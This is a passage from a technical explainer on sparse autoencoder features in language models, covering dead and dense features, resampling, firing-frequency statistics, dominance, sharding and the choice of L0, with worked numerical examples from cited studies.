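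In notes from February 2024, Anthropic researchers Templeton, Batson and Henighan offer an explanation for the shared direction, which puts nearly all its weight on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. These autoencoders subtract the decoder's constant vector before encoding, so the encoder receives an almost constant non-zero input from those neurons. If that input is always about −0.2, a weight of 5 lowers the feature's reading by 1 on every token, just as a more negative offset would. If a feature's decoder direction never becomes useful, training pushes the feature's reading down each time it fires, and changing these weights is one way to do that.

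This fits Nanda's result with the second seed, because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model and are the same in every run. The direction is then real, but it is just a good direction for switching features off and doesn't represent a concept.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the features were still dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. Bricken and colleagues had also seen more features in the cluster die with longer training. For these features, a frequency of $10^{-7}$ probably reflects when training stopped.

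### How many tokens does it take to call a feature dead?

A feature is dead only relative to a sample of text. If it fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no firings in $T$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

A feature that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens. In a sample of ten million, the chance falls to 0.005%. For a feature ten times rarer, the samples must be ten times larger to give the same chances.

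A count of zero therefore only puts an upper limit on how often the feature fires. If a feature fired at a rate of $3/T$, the chance of seeing no firings in $T$ tokens would be about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so $3/T$ is an approximate 95% upper limit. For the Neuronpedia sample of 4.7 million tokens from the first section, that limit is about 6 in 10 million.

Small counts also make a measured frequency unreliable. With $N$ expected firings, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10% for 100 firings. In the Neuronpedia sample, a feature with a true frequency of one in a million would fire about five times, so its error would be 46%. The "density" feature fired roughly 10,200 times, so its error is 1%.

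A feature's firings are not fully independent, because a document about a subject usually mentions it repeatedly. Suppose a feature with a frequency of one in a million always fires on ten tokens of the same document. Its bursts start on one token in ten million, so a sample of ten million consecutive tokens has a 37% chance of missing it, compared with 0.005% if the firings were independent. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents reduces the problem.

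Bricken and colleagues called a feature dead if it had not fired in 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. A feature with a firing frequency of $10^{-7}$ would be expected to fire about ten times in that window, so most of the ultralow cluster would count as alive. They acknowledge that this count can miss features that are dead for practical purposes. Nanda instead restarted every feature with a frequency below $10^{-5}$, and notes that this also stops the autoencoder from learning concepts that are that rare.

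### Why features die

A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. If a feature's pre-activation is negative on every token, the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty give its encoder no gradient, so the feature cannot recover. Features can easily reach this state, because when a feature fires with an unhelpful decoder vector, the penalty and the reconstruction error can both push its activation down.

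Bricken and colleagues saw the number of dead features vary with the learning rate, batch size, choice of optimizer, length of training and redundancy of the data. To bring dead features back, they used a procedure called resampling at four points during training:

1. Find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one input at random, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
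4. Scale that input to length 1 and use it as the feature's decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and set the offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for the changed weights.

Resampling reinitializes each dead feature using an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The short encoder row keeps the feature's first activations weak, so it disturbs the other features less. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

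Ghost gradients, a later method, give dead features an artificial training signal. Conerly reported in February 2024 that they helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. A bug had applied them to every feature at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the loss worse. The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues added to TopK, described in the second section, has a similar purpose.

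### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) give a different explanation of dead features in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attributing them partly to how similar the decoder vectors are. They argue that with an L1 penalty and a dictionary of similar vectors, a small change in the input can sharply change the best activations. A one-layer encoder has trouble reproducing such changes, and some features never fire.

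If two decoder vectors of length 1 are 0.1 apart, moving the input from the first to the second changes the ideal activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1), ignoring shrinkage. The activations therefore move by 1.4, 14 times as far as the input.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the effect of similarity between vectors on synthetic data with 1,024 known vectors, 16 of them active at a time. When the vectors were unrelated, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the vectors shared a strong common component, 97.7% of the features in a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 16 were dead. This is good evidence that similarity matters, but TopK has no L1 penalty, so the result isn't direct evidence for the theory about L1.

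Their remedy has two parts. One is a small penalty on squared activations, which makes the best activations change more gradually. The other gives each feature its own L1 coefficient, multiplied by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar h_{\text{ref}}}{\bar h_i}\right)^{0.5},$$

within limits of 0.01 and 10. Here $\bar h_i$ is a running average of the feature's activation over all tokens, and $\bar h_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages for the most active 5% of features. A feature with a hundredth of the reference activity gets ten times the usual penalty. That could kill slow starters, so training begins with equal penalties and phases in the weights later.

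| Model and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The new method reduced the number of dead features in every setting except the sparsest one on Pythia, but its reconstructions were always worse than the baseline's, and much worse on Llama. The baseline was also weak, because Chaudhry and colleagues used no method to revive dead features in any of their autoencoders. Gao and colleagues used one to reduce the share of dead features to 7% in a far larger TopK dictionary.

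Chaudhry and colleagues note that some of the remaining dead features on Llama may not have had enough data. Training used about 400 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens would appear about four times. They did not test whether the additional live features were interpretable, so a lower dead count means only that more of the dictionary is in use.

### The same feature on different text

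A firing frequency also depends on the corpus. If a corpus consists of several kinds of text, with shares $q_k$, and the feature fires on a fraction $p_k$ of the tokens of kind $k$, its overall frequency is

$$p = \sum_k q_k\,p_k.$$

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so it can fire on at most 0.13/0.81 = 0.16% of all tokens. On a collection of Arabic news, the feature could fire a hundred times as often with no change to the autoencoder.

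Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, use this dependence to find features for particular languages. They measured firing frequencies separately on text in 15 languages, using about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language. They counted a feature as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these criteria.

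Suppose a feature fires on 12% of Thai tokens and on nothing else. Its frequency is 0.8% on an equal mixture of 15 languages including Thai, and 0.012% on a web corpus that is 0.1% Thai. By the usual 10% threshold, it would count as dense only on Thai text.

These features were also about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features usually are. Given a description of a feature, a language model could predict whether new text would activate it, with a median accuracy of about 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Some descriptions were very broad, though. One for an English feature covers filler words, pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and more.

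The training corpus also matters, because it determines which features the autoencoder learns. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 models only on medical text. They argue that broad training data makes a dictionary use its limited capacity on frequent, generic patterns, and report that the medical autoencoders explained up to 20% more variance. A concept may therefore lack a feature in a general dictionary because it is too rare in the training text, even if the language model represents it well.

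### Are dense features a training artifact?

A feature that fires on a third of all tokens fits poorly in a sparse dictionary. The text that activates it most strongly often has no obvious subject, and many researchers suspected that such features were by-products of training.

Results with different penalties supported this suspicion. The tanh penalty that Anthropic abandoned in 2024 produced many more high-frequency features than L1, and the most frequent ones fired on over 10% of tokens. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues traced the poor interpretability of those autoencoders to these features. Even a large tanh penalty didn't remove them, though it should have if L1 suppresses them because it also penalizes strong activations.

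*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, argues that features that fire very often can be meaningful. It studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In layer 25, only about 105 of roughly 16,000 features fire this often, but together they must average more than ten firings per token.

Sun and colleagues' central experiment tests whether dense features reappear when their directions are removed from the data. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of an equal number of non-dense features.

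The autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense features, while the control still had many. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, it should have produced new ones. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not remove dense features either, since their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

This is strong evidence that the language model's activations cause dense features, but weaker evidence that each dense feature has a meaning. The control removed the same number of features, but dense features probably account for much more of the activation vectors' length, so the two treatments may have removed very different amounts of information.

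### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder vectors. Sun and colleagues score each feature $i$ by

$$s_i = \max_{j\ne i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w$ is an encoder row and $d$ a decoder vector. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but the paper checked and found that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

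Pairs of features with opposite directions make sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative. Feature activations can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one feature for the positive values and another for the negative values. Suppose the quantity is positive in the first half of each sentence and negative in the second. If both features have thresholds near zero, each fires on about half of all tokens. Both fire often in this case because the autoencoder represents one signed quantity with two non-negative numbers.

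The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different individual features. This is evidence that the subspace exists, but also a reason to be cautious about any single feature in it. Sparsity barely constrains features that fire together all the time, so an autoencoder can describe the subspace equally well with many different sets of vectors.

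### What dense features respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the features follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The main idea currently under discussion | More than 75% of steering changes in the right direction |
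| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the output | More than 0.2 of the encoder row in those directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the feature fires |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance in the activations | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

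AUC is a measure of prediction accuracy on which chance scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

The classes appear at different depths. Features for sentence position, paragraph position and meaningful words are mostly in early layers, and context-binding features are in the middle. Alphabet features become dense only at the end. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet features, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of the layer's dense features. One fires on 16% of tokens and mainly affects tokens that begin with R. Its activating examples would look random to a reader who looked only at the current word.

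Context-binding features are the most surprising class because their subject seems to change from text to text. In one document, a pair of opposite features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for its buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test this, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and had it generate a continuation. They then repeated this while steering towards each feature of a pair, at twice that feature's activation in the text. They used a language model to judge whether each continuation was closer to the phrases that had activated one feature or the other. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one in layer 12. If the direction of steering made no difference, these figures would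 be about 50%.

The judge also gave many more "unclear" verdicts when it compared the continuations with activating phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, the share of these verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a continuation naturally resembles the text it continues. The changes of verdict are better evidence, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these features represent one general property that is hard to put into words.

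The model's last matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. Nullspace features read from directions that have hardly any effect on those scores, and they appear to control how confident the model is. In layer 25, only 0.4% of features read substantially from the ten weakest directions, but 75% of those features are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense features.

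Such directions can still matter indirectly, because the model rescales the vector by its overall size before computing the scores. Suppose the useful part has length 3 and the part in a weak direction has length 4, at right angles. The total length is 5, so dividing by it leaves a useful part of length 0.6. Without the weak part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, and the differences between the scores would be 1.67 times as large, making the model's prediction more confident.

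Sun and colleagues removed these directions one at a time and measured the entropy of the predictions, which indicates how uncertain they are. Removing some of the directions changed entropy far more than removing any of 50 randomly chosen features. For the pair with the strongest effect, entropy fell, as in the example. Holding the rescaling factor fixed made the effect much smaller, which supports the proposed mechanism. Other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, and their function remains unknown.

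High frequency alone isn't a good reason to discard a feature, but Sun and colleagues explain less than half of all dense features. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. They studied the features' meanings mainly in one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

### Penalising high frequencies

Google DeepMind has taken the opposite approach and trained autoencoders to avoid dense features. A feature's firing frequency is its average number of firings per token in a batch, so the approximate gradient that trains JumpReLU thresholds to lower L0 can also lower a single feature's frequency. An earlier version of this method replaced the sparsity penalty with a penalty on frequency. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead used the frequency penalty as the second penalty mentioned earlier.

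The argument for doing this depends partly on how one averages interpretability scores. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that averaging the scores of randomly chosen features hides a few bad features that fire constantly. They also weight each score by how often the feature fires.

For example, a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 80 might have 105 features that each fire on 20% of tokens. If these dense features score 0.5 and the others 0.8, the plain average is 0.798. The dense features account for 21 of the 80 firings per token, so the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.72. Removing them would barely change the plain average but would raise the weighted one to 0.8. Weighted scores also depend on the corpus, because firing frequencies do.

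How much reconstruction worsens depends on how the autoencoder makes a feature fire less often. Suppose a concept is present on 40% of tokens, with exponentially distributed strengths as in the second section. The autoencoder could reduce its feature's firing rate to 10% by raising the threshold until only the strongest quarter of occurrences remains. This loses 16% of the concept's squared strength but frees 0.3 firings per token for other features. Alternatively, it could replace the feature with four that each fire on a different 10% of tokens. Reconstruction would be no worse, but one concept would take up four dictionary entries.

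Anthropic's tanh experiment suggests that the trade-off is real, because the autoencoders with more dense features also preserved more of the language model's performance at a given L0. It doesn't show how much performance is lost by removing dense features alone, because the penalty affected all the other features too.

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the section of DeepMind's update on the frequency penalty, objects that dense features may be directions in a subspace the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer features could improve interpretability scores but make the dictionary a worse description of the model. Sun and colleagues call such penalties ad hoc and would rather give autoencoders a separate place for dense subspaces.

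The retraining experiment supports this objection for at least part of the dense subspace. If a model tracks its position in every sentence, a dictionary with no dense features must either lose some of that information or spread it over many features. The histogram can't distinguish these two outcomes, because it lacks a right-hand tail in both.

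## What does a feature's mean activation measure?

Two features can have the same overall mean activation but differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire. Suppose a rare feature R fires on 0.1% of tokens, always at 10, while a frequent feature F fires on 10% of tokens, always at 0.1. Both have a mean activation of 0.01 over all tokens, and both have decoder vectors of length 1.

| | Feature R | Feature F |
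|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.1% | 10% |
| Mean activation when active | 10 | 0.1 |
| Overall mean activation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared activation, all tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 |

An L1 penalty is the same for both features because it is proportional to their overall mean activation. A penalty on the number of firings is 100 times as large for F. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular and the activations are accurate, deleting R adds 100 times as much squared error as deleting F. So which feature the autoencoder uses more depends on whether use is measured by firings, total activation or squared error.

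### Which mean suits which purpose?

For steering, the mean activation when active is the better starting point. Adding 10 times R's decoder vector reproduces R's usual effect when it fires, whereas adding 0.01 times it would do almost nothing. But the mean gives only the usual size of a feature's contribution, which may be too small for steering. F's usual contribution has length 0.1, which is probably too short to change the model's behaviour.

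The useful size can also differ between features. Ameisen and Batson describe a test of this in notes published by Conerly and colleagues in August 2024. They gave a model the prompt "The meaning of the word X is" and added a feature's decoder vector at the position of X. With a feature for the "Jordan" in Michael Jordan, the model completed the sentence with "to go" at a scale of 10, with something about being the most powerful at 60, and with "the greatest of all time" at 410. A similar feature from a later layer produced the name Jordan at 260. Ameisen and Batson found these scales by trying several, and report that larger models were more sensitive to the scale.

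Researchers replace a feature's activation with its average to remove the feature's information while disturbing the model as little as possible. The overall mean is the right average for this, because replacing the activation on every token with a constant $c$ gives a mean squared change of $\mathbb{E}[(f_i - c)^2]$, which is smallest at $c = \bar f_i$. For R, the overall mean gives a mean squared change of 0.0999, against 0.1 for setting the feature to zero. Using R's mean when active would set the activation to 10 on the 99.9% of tokens where the feature is inactive, for a mean squared change of 99.9.

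Replacing a feature's activation with its mean is thus nearly the same as deleting the feature if it is rare, but not if it is dense. A feature that fires at 4 on half of all tokens has an overall mean of 2, and replacing its activation with 2 causes half the total squared change that deleting it does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how OpenAI used mean replacement in 2023 as a baseline for scoring descriptions of neurons. A language model predicts the neuron's activations from the description, and the predictions replace the real values in the model that contains the neuron. The description scores 1 if that model's output stays the same, and 0 if the output changes as much as it does under mean replacement.

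Rankings need more care, since researchers often average something other than activations on single tokens. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to have known quirks, takes a feature's maximum activation in each prompt, averages these maxima over the prompts and keeps the top 150 features. If every prompt has 50 tokens, a feature that fires once per prompt at 10 gets a score of 10, and one that fires on every token at 5 gets a score of 5, although their means over all tokens are 0.2 and 5. This score suits a search for features that respond strongly to something in a prompt, but it doesn't measure how much a feature is used.

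It also helps to report how often a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. Gerasimov and colleagues did this when they compared stable features, which reappear in another training run, with unstable features, which don't. The unstable features fired less often on average, and more of the stable features had very high mean activations when active. An overall mean would have combined these two differences into one number.

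The most important features can be less reproducible than others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by how much deleting them affects the model. In seven of ten models, the top 50 features were less likely to reappear in another run than features in general. This happened in every model where a single direction accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the activation vectors, which the paper connects to a few extremely large values. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where that share was 78% and 70%, the top 50 reappeared 87% and 92% of the time.

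### Features with the same mean but different distributions

Two features can have the same firing frequency and the same two means but different distributions of activation. Suppose two features each fire 100 times in the same text. One always takes the value 1. The other takes the value 0.5 on 90 of its firings and 5.5 on the remaining 10, so its mean when active is also 1, a value it never takes. Its ten strongest firings supply 55% of its total activation and 93% of its total squared activation.

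This kind of concentration is common, at least in features that researchers have selected for a task. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured the share of a feature's total activation that came from the 30 tokens on which its average activation was highest. Across models, layers and datasets, 30% to 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features got more than half their activation from those 30 tokens. Such a feature may be responding to a few particular words, which its mean wouldn't reveal.

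Averaging a feature's weak and strong activations makes most sense if they represent the same concept to different degrees. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect. According to Zhang and Wang, the research group EleutherAI found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples were too narrow to cover its other activations, while descriptions written from a uniform sample were too broad. Descriptions written from examples drawn evenly from all activation levels scored better. This suggests that weak activations occur in a wider range of contexts, but it doesn't show whether they involve a different concept or are just noisier.

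*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related trade-off. It keeps only texts on which a feature's activation exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold leaves fewer interpretable features but makes them easier to interpret. The paper uses a threshold of 15 and suggests that a crosscoder would need a lower one. Activations have no fixed scale, so 15 has no meaning outside that setup.

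Most tests of interpretability can't distinguish weak firings from strong ones, because they only check whether a feature fires. Zhang and Wang show this with 80 synthetic features, each of which has a strong, a weak and a silent condition. For each feature they wrote a correct description and one that swaps strong and weak. Yes-or-no scoring methods gave the correct description the higher score for at most 22 of the 80 features. A method that predicts activations on a scale of 0 to 10 did so for 67, and Zhang and Wang's own method, which ranks examples by activation, did so for all 80.

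Another weakness of the 0-to-10 scale is that it depends on the feature's maximum activation, which can come from the start-of-sequence marker or another odd token. If the maximum is 100, ordinary activations between 1 and 4 all round to zero.

Outliers can also distort averages across features. In one of their interpretability tests, Conerly and colleagues give a language model two similar sentences, only one of which makes a feature fire, and ask it to predict which one. One version of the score weights each answer by the feature's activation divided by its maximum, to emphasise strong firings. If an outlier raises a feature's maximum to 100, an activation of 4 gets a weight of 0.04. The same activation gets a weight of 0.5 in a feature with a maximum of 8, so the feature with the outlier contributes very little to the average. Ranking a feature's activations, or dividing them into equal-sized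 groups, avoids this because the largest value then counts as only one observation.

### Dominance

Dominance measures how large a part of the activation on a token comes from one feature. Zhang and Wang define it as

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^m f_j(x)},$$

and average this share over all tokens. It differs from the overall mean because every token counts equally, whether its total activation is large or small. Here are the four features from the first section's worked table, counting the token on which nothing fires as zero:

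| Feature | Overall mean activation | Dominance, from activations | Dominance, from contribution sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 44% | 39% |
| B | 1.2 | 24% | 24% |
| C | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0.5 | 12.5% | 17% |

A and C have the same overall mean, but A's dominance is more than four times C's because A is often the only feature that fires. C's single strong activation can count for at most one token.

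In the last column, D gains because its decoder vector has length 4. The difference can be much larger. If a token has one feature with activation 9 and decoder norm 0.1, and another with activation 1 and decoder norm 5, the first supplies 90% of the activation but only 15% of the summed contribution sizes.

Zhang and Wang compute dominance from the encoder's output without using decoder norms, and they don't describe folding the norms in. This is harmless if all the norms are equal, and they are about 1 in the autoencoder from the sharding example discussed below. But many of their L1 autoencoders follow Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which leaves the norms free during training. Unless the norms were folded in before release, part of the dominance ranking in those autoencoders depends on how each feature happens to be scaled.

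They also describe dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation", which is a stronger claim than the measure supports. A feature can supply a large share of the activation yet have little effect on the language model's output.

### Are dominant features harder to interpret?

Zhang and Wang evaluated over 600 autoencoders, built with seven training methods on language models of up to about 2.7 billion parameters. They trained 162 of these and took the rest from public collections.

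In most of these autoencoders, a few features supply a disproportionate share of the activation. Although the dictionaries have thousands of features, the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of a token's total activation, and more than 30% in some cases. In the median autoencoder, 3.3% of the features account for half of all activation.

They also report that sparser autoencoders have more dominant features. If every feature fired half as often, with similar activations, the shares would hardly change, so a rising share implies that rarer features lose a larger fraction of their firings than frequent ones. The pattern is less general than they suggest. It held in 20 of 21 combinations of training method and dictionary size on Pythia-160M, but the correlation was negative in 9 of 20 on Gemma 2 2B.

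Their test of interpretability works as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder on short sequences of 16 tokens and keep the features that fire in at least 80 of them.
2. Sort these features by dominance, divide them into four quarters and draw 20 from each.
3. For each feature, have a language model write a short description from the 20 sequences that activate it most.
4. Take one sequence each with high, medium and low activation from the remaining ones, and have a language model rank the three using only the description. Repeat this 20 times.
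5. Count the share of rankings that are entirely correct.

Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the others 64.1%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and 65.2% of the autoencoders showed it. Random guessing would give one correct ranking in six. A judge who always spots the lowest example and guesses between the other two would get 50%, so neither group scored far above that.

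The first step also limits which features the result covers. With the usual sample of 1,600 sequences, a feature must fire in 5% of them, which means on at least 0.3% of tokens. That is about the average frequency in a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 50. The "least dominant quarter" is therefore a quarter of the fairly frequent features, and it excludes the rare features that make up much of a dictionary.

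The gap depends on the training method:

| Training method | Accuracy, most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, points | Median L0 | Median L0 as a share of vector entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 | 5% |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 | 21% |
| L1 | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 | 53% |
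| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 | 127% |

P-annealing starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of firings. For JumpReLU and Gated, the difference is not significant. Zhang and Wang attribute this to settings that made these autoencoders far too dense. In the typical Gated autoencoder, more features fire on a token than the vector has entries, so no feature can have a large share.

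They tested this explanation with 105 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, where they could control sparsity. They measured how much more strongly each feature correlates with its best-matching concept than with the second best. This gap was significantly smaller for dominant features in all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders, which supports the explanation for that method. It was significantly smaller in only 3 of the 15 Gated autoencoders, so density may not fully explain the result there.

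Firing frequency doesn't explain the gap between dominant and less dominant features. Frequent features might be harder to describe regardless of dominance, so Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same autoencoder that fired about equally often, within ten percentile points. The gap was 2.1 points with this matching and 1.6 without it. The paired features could still differ in kind, for example if more of the dominant ones respond to grammar or position.

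Other checks make the size of the effect look uncertain. When the models that write and judge the descriptions were swapped on six autoencoders, the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points but kept the same direction. On two other autoencoders, the ranking test found gaps of 9.5 and 11.8 points, but a yes-or-no test found no gap for the same features. The descriptions of dominant features may therefore be about as good as those of other features at predicting whether the feature fires, but worse at predicting how strongly.

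The result is also weaker on newer models. In autoencoders for three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, dominant features scored lower in 42%, 50% and 42% of cases, no more than expected by chance. These autoencoders all use BatchTopK, the method with the largest gap in the main test. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 75%. Dominance is worth checking in a particular dictionary, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that its dominant features are worse.

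### Near-duplicates and sharding

Dominant features are also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors is at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Even in that quarter, only 0.2% to 3.8% of features had any redundant partner, depending on the training method.

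Some redundant pairs among the dominant features add nearly the same vector on different tokens, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call sharding. For instance, instead of one feature for colour, an autoencoder could have several, each of which fires when colour comes up in a particular grammatical setting. The encoder rows of redundant pairs among the dominant features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.43, compared with 0.66 for redundant pairs elsewhere.

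The worked example comes from a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The two features' decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder rows have a cosine similarity of 0.21. In a sample of text, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and both fired on the same token only 7 times.

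To test whether the two decoder vectors have the same effect on the language model, they wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither feature fired at the last token. They then added each vector separately at that token, scaled to the same length, and measured the model's score for "aim" as the next word. The score rose by 0.56 on average with one vector and 0.61 with the other. Vectors from two unrelated features raised it by about 0.47 less.

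The similar effects are not very surprising, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.74 point in largely the same direction. Zhang and Wang also chose "aim" after exploring which words responded. Articles and possessives differ grammatically, so a dictionary with separate features for them isn't clearly wrong. The case does show that two features that rarely fire together can still push the model's prediction the same way.

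Nobody knows how common this is. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of redundant pairs fire on largely separate tokens, but so do 80% of comparable pairs with unrelated decoder vectors, so separate firing is weak evidence by itself. Between 2.6% and 3.8% of redundant pairs both fire separately and have dissimilar encoder rows. Zhang and Wang then gave a language model unlabeled contexts from redundant pairs that fire separately and from control pairs. It consistently classified 15.8% of the redundant pairs as two subclasses of one broader category, such as "they" and "he or she", against 3.3% of the controls. About half of the pairs had too few examples for it to decide.

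Where sharding occurs, it affects every number in this section. If "the" and the possessives count as one concept, that concept occurred on 366 tokens in the sample, but no single feature has that frequency. Its total activation and dominance are also split across features, so a concept the model uses constantly can appear in the statistics as several features of moderate importance.

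## Can an autoencoder be sparse and still have learned the wrong features?

Papers that propose a new training method usually compare it with older ones by plotting reconstruction error against L0. A method counts as better if it has lower error at the same L0, or lower L0 at the same error. These plots make the choice of L0 look like a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no correct value.

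In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained below it learns features that mix several concepts. They also show that such an autoencoder can have lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features, so the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would make the wrong dictionary look better.

### Slightly too few firings

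Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with synthetic data. They chose five perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space to represent five concepts, each present in 40% of samples. The average number of concepts per sample, which they call the true L0, is therefore 5 × 0.4 = 2. Concept 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other.

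A BatchTopK autoencoder with five features and an L0 of 2 learned the five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out an unlucky starting point. Training moved the autoencoder away from that solution, and the features for concepts 1 to 4 each picked up a component of concept 0. This component became negative when they changed the correlation to −0.4, and was absent when there was no correlation. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the features hardly resembled the concepts.

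Negative mixing could be a serious problem in language, where many subjects rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

They then built a larger model with 50 concepts in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, where the most frequent concept occurs about seven times as often as the rarest. The autoencoder again learned the correct features at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every feature was affected. The dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

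### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, but there is only room for feature 1 to fire. If its direction is exactly that of concept 1, written $c_1$, the reconstruction misses concept 2 and the squared error is 1. Now tilt the feature slightly towards concept 2, so that its encoder and decoder both use the direction

$$\frac{c_1 + \varepsilon\,c_2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

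The error falls to $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which is 0.80 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When concept 1 occurs alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, or about 0.01. A tilt of 0.1 therefore lowers the error on a token with both concepts by 20 times as much as it raises the error on a token with only concept 1.

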